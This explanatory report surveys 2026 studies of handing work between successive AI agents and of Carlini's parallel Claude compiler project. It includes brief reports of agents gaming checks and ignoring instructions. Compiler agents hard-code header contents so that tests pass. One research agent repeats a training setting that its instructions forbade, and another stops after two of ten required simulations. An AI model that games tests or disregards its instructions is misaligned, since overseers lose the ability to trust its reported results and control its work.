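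A benchmark of this kind can't measure the value of project context, because neither the model nor the people have any, and the tasks require very little. This limitation matters more as time horizons grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours of a skilled newcomer's work on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the ratios in the table held for work on an established project, a maintainer could do a comparable job in between one and a half and five hours. If the newcomer's disadvantage is instead a fixed hour or two, the maintainer would need about 25 hours, and a model with a 27-hour horizon would be much closer to replacing her.

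The November 2026 report also added open-ended tasks. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of them useful. This may be a failure of judgment, as the article suggests, but missing context could be part of the explanation, because METR's staff know which evaluations they have already tried and what they still need.

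METR also ran the 2025 trial that Patel mentioned to Amodei, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. One plausible reason is that the developers had a detailed knowledge of their code that the tools of the time lacked. METR (2025) later had agents work alone on issues from the same projects, and raised the concern that some issue descriptions might be too brief for an agent to work from.

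METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with more recent tools, in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight with the older Opus 4.6. Everyone received the same task, so the pilot measured the benefit of a better model, not the benefit of knowing a project.

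### Taking over an interrupted job

KC and Budathoki come closer to testing notes. They had an agent work on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from public software projects that uses automatic tests to check whether a fix works. Each task would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. They interrupted the agent at up to three moments per task: after its first change to the program, after its first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. This gave 181 handoff points.

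At each one, they froze the files and started a successor with one of four sets of information:

- **Files alone.** The half-finished program and the original task.
- **Full record.** The same, plus everything the predecessor had done and seen.
- **Free notes.** The same files, plus a prose summary of the predecessor's work.
- **Structured notes.** The same files, plus a form. Software filled in facts such as which files had changed and how the last test had gone. A model filled in the rest, including what was still uncertain and what to do next.

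The predecessor in the main study was Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and the successors were the same model and two others of similar size, Gemma and Devstral. The table shows the median number of steps, counting each action and each result separately, and the share of tasks that passed the tests at the end.

| Successor | Measure | Files alone | Full record | Free notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
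| Qwen | Steps | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Qwen | Solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Steps | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Gemma | Solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Steps | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| Devstral | Solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

Besides saving 20 to 59 percent of the steps, information from the predecessor cut the total text the model had to process during the takeover by 42 to 63 percent, not counting the work of writing the notes. The half-finished files alone helped surprisingly little. Qwen's own runs on these tasks took a median of 107 steps, so a Qwen successor with only the files did almost as much work as an agent starting from nothing.

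The effect on the number of tasks solved was smaller and depended on the successor model. The full record helped all three models, by 6 to 15 percentage points. Notes clearly helped only Devstral, while the gains for Qwen and Gemma could have been due to chance.

These averages combine two different jobs. At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the predecessor had already fixed the issue, and the successor only had to notice this and leave the fix alone. Devstral ended up without a working fix in 23 percent of these cases when it had only the files, but in less than 2 percent when it also had free notes. This difference accounts for 13 of the net 17 additional tasks that Devstral got right with free notes, so the notes helped it mostly by stopping it from spoiling finished work.

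At 110 other points, the work was unfinished, which is the usual reason for a handoff. Successors given only the files solved 14 to 24 percent of these tasks, and the best of the other formats raised this to 24 to 28 percent. Gemma did slightly worse with notes than without. A description of someone else's incomplete attempt usually didn't help an agent solve a problem it couldn't already solve.

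### Why failed attempts are expensive to inherit

For all three models, successors that had only the files had the most trouble when they took over just after a failed test and one attempt to respond to it. Qwen needed a median of 122 steps from that point, compared with 93 to 101 from the other two kinds of handoff point. Devstral needed 191, compared with about 170.

By that stage the predecessor had run a test, seen how the program failed, and changed the code in response. The successor finds the changed code but no record of the failure. It can't tell whether the change is the start of the right fix or a guess that the predecessor was about to abandon, so it has to rerun the tests and reconstruct the reasoning.

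Telling the successor what had happened was correspondingly valuable for Devstral and Qwen. Devstral solved 19 percent of these tasks with the files alone and 39 percent with either the full record or free notes. For Qwen, the full record raised the share from 35 to 48 percent. But Gemma's share fell from 39 to 32 percent with free notes. There were only 31 handoff points of this kind, so Gemma's drop amounts to two tasks. These tasks were probably also harder on average, since an agent that solves an issue at once never sees a failed test. Their difficulty may explain some of the extra steps, but not the differences between formats, because each successor took over the same tasks in every format.

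Research produces many failed attempts, but a project's files mostly preserve what worked. A successor who reads the training code can see the settings the departing researcher chose, but not the dozen others that made training unstable. If KC and Budathoki's result carries over to research, a record of failures is the part of a handoff most worth keeping.

No format was best on every task. Notes sometimes described the earlier work correctly but left out the exact test command the successor needed. Some successors trusted a predecessor's mistaken interpretation and continued its unproductive approach, and some spent their effort separating useful evidence from old dead ends in the full record. Only the successor with the full record succeeded on one task, while only the one with structured notes succeeded on another, because those notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the predecessor's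 doubts about its partial fix.

KC and Budathoki compared successors that had notes with successors that didn't, but not with anyone who already knew the project. The predecessor had also arrived cold and had worked on only one issue, so it had very little project context to pass on. The notes halved a successor's steps, which shows that they saved it from repeating the predecessor's work, but a successor with that saving could still be far slower than a maintainer.

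The tests were also lenient, since patches like group B's could pass them. The projects are public, so the models may have seen some of the code in training, an advantage they would not have with a laboratory's private code. All three models were much less capable than today's leading models. A stronger successor might need notes less, because it can reconstruct more from the files, or it might make better use of the notes.

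Each job also had only one handoff and one agent working at a time, so neither repeated summarizing nor confusion from simultaneous edits could add to the overhead.

### Knowing where the work stands

A successor has to work out what is true now from whatever it receives, and earlier parts of that record may be out of date. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tests this with HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, took over from GPT-5.

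In 739 of the tasks, the successor had to continue a conversation, a customer order or a report on unfinished coding. For example, if a user had chosen a plan and later changed its region, the successor had to keep the plan and update the region. In another task, the predecessor had already changed the address on an order, so the successor had to report the change without making it again. Each task had 8 to 17 requirements, and the table shows how often GPT-5.4 met all of them.

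| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Last part of the record | 44.7% |
| Structured note | 52.1% |
| Full record | 57.9% |
| The correct current state | 85.3% |

The first three were about equally long. All six models met every requirement most often with the full record, but even then they succeeded only 42 to 58 percent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 the correct current state, it succeeded far more often. Many of its failures with the full record therefore came from misjudging the current state, an error that complete logs alone do not prevent.

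The advantage of structured notes is less secure than the table suggests. An older model, GPT-4.1, wrote both the notes and the summaries, and a length limit cut off 284 of the 739 summaries. When Li and colleagues compared only complete summaries with notes written from the same information, structured notes still scored three points out of 100 higher on average. A change in scoring weakens the result more. All six models met all the requirements more often with a structured note than with the last part of the record. But when the researchers also required the reported order status to match in one more field, five of the six did worse with the structured note, though most of those differences could be chance.

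The other 300 tasks give clearer results. In each, GPT-5 or another agent program running it had begun to investigate a software issue, and after ten actions the successor had to say which lines of code were relevant. Li and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 1, taking off points for missing relevant lines and for naming irrelevant ones. The models scored between 0.03 and 0.15 when given the last part of the record, and between 0.19 and 0.26 when given a structured note of the same length.

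In 217 of the 300 tasks, the predecessor saw a relevant file early and then moved to other parts of the code, so the last part of the record did not mention that file. On average, the structured notes kept 93 percent of the relevant file names that the predecessor had seen, while the last part of the record kept 13 percent. A successor that reads only the last part of the record learns what its predecessor was doing when it stopped, which may not be what matters.

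Short notes and a full record can also work together. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model starts every step with a short list of facts, hypotheses and jobs. Entries can include the numbers of the observations they rest on, and ordinary software stores those observations in an archive. If a test fails or the model reopens a job it had marked as finished, the software shows the model the original observations again.

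On 150 SWE-bench tasks, Zheng and colleagues compared this with a version that brought back observations only for entries still in use. Also bringing back the observations behind finished work raised the share of tasks solved from 80.0 to 86.9 percent, while the model processed about the same amount of text. One agent did each task from start to finish, so the experiment didn't test succession, but a successor could use the same links. In a large archive, they could lead from a failed test back to evidence that nobody would have thought to look for. Observations that the model never linked to anything are harder to recover. The software looks for them by matching file names and words, which might still miss the lit lamps in the machine example.

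### Changing models at the handoff

A six-month project will probably outlast the model that started it. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when one model takes over from a weaker or stronger one. The experiments paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some successors got the edited files and the full record, and others got only the files.

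The table shows how much of the gap between the weaker and the stronger model each arrangement recovered. A score of 0 percent means the pair solved as many tasks as the weaker model did alone, and 100 percent means it solved as many as the stronger model did alone.

| Handoff | What the successor received | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger | Files and full record | 47% | 36% |
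| Weaker to stronger | Files alone | 64% | 84% |
| Stronger to weaker | Files and full record | 50% | 79% |
| Stronger to weaker | Files alone | 28% | 53% |

A stronger model's record helped a weaker successor, but a weaker model's record hindered a stronger successor, probably because the stronger model continued lines of thought it would not have started itself. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its success rate only slightly, from 69.3 to 70.5 percent.

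Inheriting the record was also expensive, because a long history adds to the cost of every step. Handing a task from Haiku to Opus with the full record cost $1.61 per task. Discarding Haiku's attempt and restarting with Opus cost $0.90 per task, including the discarded work, and solved more tasks.

This complicates the plan in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, where each new model inherits its predecessor's notes, because it suggests that a better model should be suspicious of its predecessor's reasoning. But a laboratory would still want to keep the old model's experimental results, even if it discarded the old model's interpretation of them.

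In a smaller test, the inherited record was mostly evidence. The GPT models searched the web for answers to difficult questions, and Sol took over from Luna after 23 steps on average. Sol recovered 96 percent of the gap, so Luna's searches hardly misled it. They also saved it little work, since Sol still needed 30 steps after taking over, compared with 33 when it started from nothing.

These results seem to conflict with KC and Budathoki's, in which the full record helped every successor. KC and Budathoki used models that were closer in size, and they told the successor that the record was another agent's history and should be checked. Ganz and colleagues passed the record on without comment, but adding a comment made little difference in their own test, so the gap in ability between the models is probably the more important reason the results differ.

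### Whether the same model makes a better successor

The handoff studies provide no clear evidence that copies of one model understand each other's notes better than different models do, but none of them isolates the effect.

In KC and Budathoki's main experiment, free notes written by Qwen saved Qwen 46 percent of its steps and saved the other two models 30 to 33 percent. Qwen may have saved more because the notes came from the same model, or because it is better at using notes. When the researchers let the other models go first, Devstral saved 23 percent with free notes from another copy of itself and 30 percent with notes from Qwen. It also saved more with Qwen's full record than with its own. This comparison isn't exact, because the predecessors had stopped at different points in their work.

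HSC-Bench provides similar tentative evidence. GPT-5 had produced the histories, and it met every requirement in 53 percent of the tasks when it continued from its own full record. Three of the other six models did better and three did worse.

Ganz and colleagues compared summaries by the outgoing and the incoming model, though they did not test handoffs between copies of one model. With the Claude pair, the successor solved two or three percentage points more tasks when the outgoing model had written the summary, even when the outgoing model was the weaker of the two and both had the same record to summarize. With the GPT pair, it made no detectable difference which model wrote the summary. A laboratory that upgrades its model partway through a project therefore has a modest reason to have the old model write the handoff.

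## Engram: research passed from one AI agent to the next

The successors in the coding studies knew what they had to finish, but in research a successor must also decide what to try next. Engram, which a group at MIT released in March 2026, is one of the best-documented systems in which successive AI agents do this. In *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization*, Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used it to design algorithms for computer systems and removed parts of the handoff to see how much each one mattered.

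### One agent's turn

A new agent starts with an empty context window, a description of the problem and two collections of files. The research digest contains a short entry from each earlier agent. The archive contains what those agents produced, including every program they tested, its score, the simulator's output and a log of their reasoning.

The agent reads the digest first and looks up details in the archive as needed. Before it writes any code, it has to state what it will try and why. It then writes a program, runs it in a simulator, and works out which test cases went worst and what is limiting the score. If a result surprises it, it is instructed to add diagnostic output and rerun the same program before changing anything else.

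The agent repeats this cycle until it runs out of promising ideas, then writes its own entry under fixed headings. The entry gives its best result, what it tried and why, what it learned, what the next agent should do, and which approaches failed. The software adds the entry to the digest, stores the agent's files in the archive and starts a successor.

One published entry comes from the eighth agent in a run on moving data between data centers. The agent had listed the prices of all 4,970 links in the network and found 446 very cheap ones, but routing data through them saved nothing. In the entry, it explains that these links don't lead to the required destinations and recommends a different method. It also warns that it overwrote its predecessor's better program, and tells its successor to restore that program before doing anything else. This is a useful handoff, although the agent stopped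 after two simulations when it had been instructed to run at least ten.

Because agents add entries instead of rewriting the previous note, Engram avoids the repeated summarizing that did so much harm in Liu's relays. But the digest keeps growing, and Karimi and colleagues leave pruning it to future work.

Agents are also free to question the digest. In the same run, the seventh agent retested an idea that the first and third had marked as ineffective, and abandoned it too. Karimi and colleagues see this freedom as protection against inherited mistakes, but it can also waste experiments. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an agent tried the same training length at least six times, even though the researchers' notes explicitly prohibited it.

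### The cheapest way to copy data between clouds

In the main test problem, a program has to find the cheapest way to copy a large dataset from one data center to several others within a time limit, across the networks of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each link has a price and a speed. Sending data through an intermediate location can be cheaper than sending it directly, and several destinations can share part of a route. With 71 locations there are 2<sup>50410</sup> possible configurations, too many to check them all.

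An obvious approach is to build a cheap tree of links from the source to every destination. Cloudcast, the best published human design, instead writes the problem as a set of equations and simplifies them until a standard solver can find a good answer. Its plans for the benchmark cost $626.

Karimi and colleagues ran each system ten times with OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, and allowed 100 simulations per run. The lowest cost Engram found in each run averaged $664.80 ($662 in the March preprint). Its best run with o3 reached $625, a dollar less than Cloudcast.

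The closest competitor, at an average of $705.80, was Glia, an earlier system from the same group that starts four independent agents and keeps the best result. Glia's agents share nothing, so they often had to rediscover what another had already learned. The best program any of them wrote still used a tree and cost $687. Three systems that repeatedly modify earlier programs, guided mainly by the programs' scores, averaged between $718 and $782. Their best programs also used trees.

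In one Engram run, an early agent had a program that cost $772. The next agent tried to formulate the problem for a solver, and the cost rose to $1,104. A follow-up attempt did no better, and the digest recorded that there were no opportunities to improve. But the agent after that kept using the solver, gave it fewer links to consider, and brought the cost down to $644. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, a blog post by one of Engram's developers, credits the digest for this improvement because it recorded both why the earlier agent had tried a solver and how badly the attempt had scored.

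Agents also had reasons besides the digest to persist. Every agent's task description included an instruction to use a solver, advice against trees, and the human design's cost as a target. Engram's general instructions also included guidance not to switch to a simpler method as soon as a solver failed, and results got worse when the researchers removed the guidance on persistence. Glia's agents had the same task description, but their best program still used a tree, so the description alone was not enough for o3.

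Without the hint about solvers, Engram's average cost with o3 rose to $797.70, but one run still found a solver-based design that cost about $623. The run's eighteenth agent wrote the winning program. It explained in the comments that changes made after the sixteenth agent's turn had worsened the results, so it went back to that agent's design and built on it.

### What the digest and the archive contributed

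Karimi and colleagues repeated the o3 experiment with parts of Engram missing.

| Arrangement | Average best cost |
|---|---|
| One agent, no handoff | $902.60 |
| One agent with compaction | $765.70 |
| Successive agents that inherit only the best program | $700.30 |
| Engram without the digest | $682.00 |
| Engram without the archive | $667.30 |
| Full Engram | $664.80 |

Starting afresh with the best program so far saved $202 of the $238 that separates the single agent from full Engram, or 85 percent. The written findings look more valuable if we compare the results with Cloudcast, the human design. Agents that inherited only a program ended $74 above Cloudcast's cost, and the digest and archive together reduced this gap to $39.

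Removing the digest raised the cost by $17, while removing the archive raised it by only $2.50, an increase that could easily be chance over ten runs. Karimi and colleagues think a successor can quickly learn where the research stands from the digest but wastes much of its context window if it has to reconstruct the reasoning from logs. The full record was more useful than notes in Liu's games, but the notes there were very short and the record fit in the context window, whereas an Engram agent has to search the archive and know what to look for.

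Karimi and colleagues report that the single agent used up its capacity for reasoning and ran fewer meaningful experiments than the relay did, so the table doesn't show how it would have done after the same amount of experimenting. Using compaction to keep it going helped, but it still did worse than a series of fresh agents that inherited only a program.

### Why a fresh start can beat a long history

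Karimi and colleagues deliberately replace agents before a long history can degrade their work. As the context window fills, a model's attention to earlier material becomes uneven, so it may overlook a finding that is still in its context. A successor reads a short digest instead of the full history, which leaves less material for it to overlook.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, tested the value of a fresh start more directly. They let an agent work on a programming contest problem until its score had almost stopped improving. They then either continued that session or gave the best program to a new agent that knew nothing else about the earlier attempts. Over the next 30 proposals, continuing improved the score by 1.6 percent and cost $6.66, while starting fresh improved it by 4.5 percent and cost $3.44. The fresh start cost less because each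 step had less text to process. The results are averages of only three repetitions. Groups of four agents working in parallel benefited even more from a restart.

As sessions grew longer, the agents reasoned less and made smaller changes. On another task, speeding up a program for a simulated chip, single agents proposed nothing in 532 of 763 turns, and in all but one of those turns the agent said it could get no further. One agent said it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 clock cycles. It later got down to 1,644, and a team that restarted periodically reached 1,077.

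Tan and colleagues think an agent becomes anchored to its own past attempts. This explanation differs from uneven attention and is less favorable to notes, since a list of failures might also discourage a successor. Engram's form partly guards against this by having agents explain why an approach failed and stating that later agents may try it again in another way.

In these experiments, the new agents did well without notes. Tan and colleagues suggest that the best program already contains most of what earlier agents learned. That is plausible when the goal is a faster program, but research also produces findings that don't appear in the best code, such as why a promising experiment failed. The researchers did not test a restart with a digest, so we don't know whether notes would have helped or hurt their agents.

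Notes may also save time without improving the final result. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five agents that could keep information from one task to the next. All five made faster progress on average, mainly because they reached a first working solution sooner, but their final results were not consistently better.

As in Liu's experiment, the single agents that a relay outperformed did not have a veteran researcher's experience. A researcher who has spent six months on a project may also get attached to her own ideas, but she can benefit from the project's history without keeping all of it in mind.

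### A stronger model and other problems

Engram's lead over independent restarts almost disappeared when Karimi and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.2. Without the hint about solvers, Engram averaged $622.50 and Glia $623.50, and both beat the human design. A single agent did worse, at $666.40. With the hint, the single agent got down to $630.10, compared with $622.30 for Engram.

One explanation is that GPT-5.2 could work out enough in a single session not to need a predecessor's findings. This would fit Liu's result that relays lose little in worlds an agent can understand quickly, since notes can also add little there. Another is that no plan can cost much less than $622, in which case the digest could not have helped much. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a harder problem.

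The second test problem was to distribute requests among four copies of a language model so that users wait as little as possible. Engram's average response time was about 24 seconds, compared with 25.7 for Glia. Engram also beat a method that a researcher with more than twenty years of experience had spent two weeks designing. Engram's best program handles short prompts first and holds a request back if it would nearly fill a machine's memory. On a third problem, reordering tables so that a language model can reuse earlier computation, Engram and Glia were practically tied, with scores of 0.721 and 0.719.

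Engram beat the best human result on eight of nine problems and came within 2 percent on the other. These results are impressive, but they are weaker evidence about handoffs than they seem, because on six of the problems Karimi and colleagues compared Engram with only one other AI system, OpenEvolve, which modifies earlier programs and keeps no research digest. OpenEvolve also beat the human result on four of those six. The evidence that written findings beat independent restarts comes from the other three problems, and only the o3 result on moving data shows a large advantage.

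That comparison is reasonably fair because Engram and Glia had the same limit on simulations and each cost about $30 per run. OpenEvolve cost less than $7 per run on the same problem, so it might have done better with the same budget.

### Research with a simulator and a score

People chose the problems for Engram's agents. Before the agents started, people had decided that the cost of copying data was worth reducing, built a simulator and defined the score. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) divides research "taste" into proposing new ideas and judging whether they are good. Engram's agents had to propose ideas, but much of the judging was built into the simulator. Akhbari also warns that gains on a score matter only to the extent that the score tracks the quality researchers want.

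A score also makes a bad handoff less dangerous. If an entry in the digest wrongly dismisses an idea, a later agent can test the idea again and discover the mistake. With enough computing power, a departing researcher's successor can also retest some conclusions, such as which setting keeps training stable. But no simulator can score a judgment about which odd result deserves a second look, or whether the project is still pursuing the right question. A mistaken judgment of this kind could pass from one digest entry to the next without any experiment exposing it.

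The human designs are a benchmark for the finished programs, but they don't measure the value of long experience with a project. The routing expert had two weeks, and the published designs don't show what people would have achieved with another hundred simulations. Engram's agents also started with a full description of the problem, so they didn't have to recover months of undocumented context. Testing the value of long experience would require giving a relay of agents a project that someone already knows well, and having that person continue it separately with the same computing budget.

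## Sixteen agents on one compiler, and the cost of coordination

Engram's agents took turns, so none had to deal with changes another was making at the same time. In a larger experiment from February 2026, 16 instances of Claude worked on one program at once. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler for the programming language C for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working copy of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

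The project combined a parallel team with a relay, and it is one of the best examples of short-lived instances finishing something large. At one stage, however, extra instances were useless, and controlled experiments from the same year help explain why.

### Locks, files and tests instead of conversation

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the project and describes it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Each agent worked in an isolated workspace with its own copy of the code. When a session ended, a simple loop started a new one in a fresh workspace, with no memory of the last. Every instance had instructions to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of what it was doing, work out what to do next, and continue until the compiler was perfect.

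The agents could not message one another, and none of them was in charge. To claim a task, an agent created a text file, called a lock file, in a shared folder and named it after the task, such as "parse_if_statement". If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that managed the shared code, accepted only the earlier claim, and the other agent had to choose another task. An agent that finished its task merged its changes with everyone else's, uploaded the result and deleted the lock file. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts.

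Carlini told the agents to maintain detailed documentation and progress files to help them get oriented. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found a document in each of the 32 source directories, averaging 560 lines. The total of about 18,000 lines is a lot to read before starting work, but an agent with a job in one directory could begin with that directory's document. Agents that got stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches, the information that took successors in the coding studies the most effort to reconstruct.

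Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. A new instance could see from the failing tests what still needed doing, so no predecessor had to explain it. He kept the printed results to a few lines and sent the details to a log, because long output would have filled the context window. He found that Claude would readily spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1 or 10 percent of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something. Different agents got different samples, so that together they covered everything.

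A few agents had standing jobs. One merged duplicate code, one made the compiler faster, one improved the programs it produced, and one worked on documentation. The agents wrote the compiler in Rust, and another agent criticized its design from the point of view of an experienced Rust programmer.

### What an average session contributed

Carlini's totals give the following averages, taking the number of sessions as 2,000.

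| | Whole project | Per session |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20,000 | $10 |
| Input tokens | 2 billion | 1 million |
| Output tokens | 140 million | 70,000 |
| Lines in the finished compiler | 100,000 | 50 |

An agent's model processes the session's history again at every step, so token totals like this one normally count the same text many times. The average session therefore read less than a million tokens of new material.

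If all 16 agents ran without a break for 14 days, the average session lasted 2.7 hours. Carlini reports that new instances spent significant time getting oriented, especially once the project was large, but unlike Ought's programmers, they still had plenty of time to work.

Fifty lines of code are about 500 tokens, so less than 1 percent of what an average session wrote survives as code in the compiler. The rest included reasoning, commands, documentation and code that later sessions replaced. We can't tell how much of it a single long-tenured programmer would have avoided, because Carlini had no comparison group. He estimates that the project cost a fraction of the cost of writing the compiler himself, but he didn't compare the team with one agent working alone for longer, or with 2,000 sessions run one after another.

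At roughly ten tokens per line, the finished compiler would fill a million-token context window. By the end, no instance could have kept the whole program in context and still had room to work on it.

### The Linux kernel stall

At first, the work was easy to divide because the test suites contained hundreds of separate failures, and each agent could claim a different one. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile.

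The agents then moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and got stuck. Compiling the kernel was one large test that either passed or failed, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have, and lock files didn't help because there was only one task to claim.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established compiler that could already build the kernel correctly. A compiler translates each of the kernel's files separately, so different compilers can handle different files. His new test program compiled a random selection of files with the agents' compiler and the rest, which were most of the kernel, with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the selected files. If it failed, the program could switch some of those files to GCC and test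 again to narrow down which ones caused the failure. Each agent could then look for a different bug in a different group of files.

Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, although each worked alone. Identifying these pairs required an additional method.

Carlini used a complete, correct answer to divide the kernel problem, but research projects don't usually have one. Sometimes an earlier success can be used instead. If last month's training run was stable and this month's isn't, thirty instances can each restore a different part of the old setup to find which change caused the instability. Each test requires a training run, which takes more compute than compiling a file, and the number of cases to test rises quickly if two changes do harm only in combination. This method can't be used if no earlier version worked.

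### New features that broke old ones

Near the end of the project, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with stricter automatic checks that blocked changes that made existing tests fail. He also tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, and fixes and new features kept breaking other parts of the compiler.

The agents' compiler relies on GCC for the earliest stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, which needs 16-bit code. The compiler can produce this code, but the result takes up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Programs built with the agents' compiler also run more slowly than those built with GCC with all optimizations turned off.

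Lost project context is one possible reason for the late breakages. An instance that had joined two hours earlier might have lacked information about which other parts of the compiler depended on the code it was changing. But the model's ability was clearly a limit too. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier models, and Opus 4.5 could not produce a compiler that handled any large real program. Opus 4.6, the model used here, got much further, though its instances had no more memory of the project than Opus 4.5's did.

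Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the widely used compiler software LLVM, examined the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler a competent textbook implementation, like one a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and sees nothing new in it. The first major contribution already laid out the basic architecture, which closely follows standard practice, and the main parts have good design documents.

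Lattner was more critical of design choices that seemed intended to pass tests rather than solve the general problem. Tildes' *The Claude C compiler*, a forum discussion of his review, quotes two of them. The optimizer rereads text the compiler has already produced instead of using a proper internal representation. And instead of reading the standard header files that C programs rely on, the compiler has the parts its tests need hard-coded. Lattner considered this last flaw the most serious, because it suggested the compiler would not work well beyond its tests.

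John Regehr, who studies compiler bugs, tested the compiler on randomly generated programs, looking for any it mistranslated without reporting an error. He described the results in *Claude C compiler* in March 2026. An earlier trial by someone else had found 14 such errors in 101 programs from one generator and 5 in 101 from another. Regehr reduced each failing program to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to fix, with GCC and LLVM for comparison and no other guidance. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 further programs from each generator revealed no more errors.

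This is encouraging for anyone who wants to hand a project to successors. Codex came from a different company and had no experience of the project, yet it repaired the compiler without causing the chaos Regehr had half expected. It went badly wrong once, on a faulty test program, and Regehr noticed and discarded the result. But he didn't check whether the fixes suited the design, so they could include patches like those that ruined the compiler in Naur's account. The generators also cover only part of C, and Regehr doesn't regard the compiler as even a useful prototype for professionals.

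### Whether the project had an architect

Fred Brooks, who managed development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a system's design should come from one mind, or from a few that agree closely. A long-tenured architect might have helped with the weaknesses that Lattner found. She would have objected when an agent wrote header contents into the compiler to make a test pass, and would have remembered the decision when it caused trouble later. One agent reviewed the design, but none was responsible for protecting it over the whole two weeks.

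Carlini did part of an architect's work. He decided what the compiler had to do and chose some design features, including an internal representation that allows several rounds of optimization. He watched for recurring mistakes and wrote tests to catch them. When the agents stalled on the kernel, he saw why and invented the comparison with GCC that got them going again. He had also used the same project to test every model in the Claude 4 series, so he had far more experience with the project than any instance did. Because he stayed throughout, the project had partial turnover, in the sense used for the menswear stores.

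But Carlini didn't write the compiler or direct individual tasks, and most of his interventions concerned how to organize the agents' work rather than how to build a compiler. The programmer who blogs as antirez found it hard to see why anyone would steer agents so little except as a demonstration, arguing that in ordinary use a few hints from a person completely change the quality of an agent's work. Finding out how much Carlini's involvement mattered would require repeating the project without his interventions, and again with an expert reviewing the design every day.

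Experience at Cursor, which makes programming tools, suggests that instances can do some of an architect's job themselves. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) summarizes experiments by Cursor's Wilson Lin in which hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines of code for one project. According to Cursor's *Scaling agents*, the agents at first coordinated through a single shared file that they had to lock before updating. Most spent their time waiting, so twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Carlini's agents avoided this queue because each lock covered one task.

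After Cursor changed the locking system, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish. Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether the project was complete.

A compiler also requires unusually little work from an architect, because its design has been standard for decades. Lattner points out that the model had learned from existing compilers in training. A new instance therefore started with most of the knowledge it needed, which would not be true in a research project that is developing its own theory.

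### Brooks's count of channels

Brooks is better known for explaining why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The newcomers need training, which takes up their colleagues' time, and they add to the number of people who have to coordinate. If each of *n* workers has to coordinate with each of the others, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Two workers have one channel between them, four have six, and 16 have 120. Doubling a large team roughly quadruples the number of channels.

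A simple model shows how coordination could cancel out the benefit of extra workers. Suppose every worker spends 5 percent of their time on each colleague. In a team of *n*, each worker has 1 − 0.05(*n* − 1) of their time left, so the team does the work of *n*(1 − 0.05(*n* − 1)) undisturbed workers. A team of ten does the work of 5.5, a team of 16 does the work of only 4, and a team of 21 spends all its time coordinating. If each colleague takes up only 1 percent of a worker's time, a team of 16 does the work of 13.6, and output rises until the team has about 50 members.

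Carlini's agents seem to have avoided most of this coordination work. Each dealt with one shared repository instead of 15 colleagues, so the team had 16 links to maintain instead of 120. An agent only needed to know which tasks were taken and whether the tests still passed. But the agents' work was still interdependent, because two agents that never communicate can write code that doesn't fit together. Several researchers have measured how often this happens.

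### When two agents do worse than one

For *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues had programmers write new features for 12 open-source software libraries, then paired these to make 652 tasks. The features in each pair were compatible but usually required changes to the same code. Two agents were each given one feature to build, worked on separate copies of the program and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged their code and ran the tests for both features.

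Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks. When one agent built both features alone, the success rate was about twice as high.

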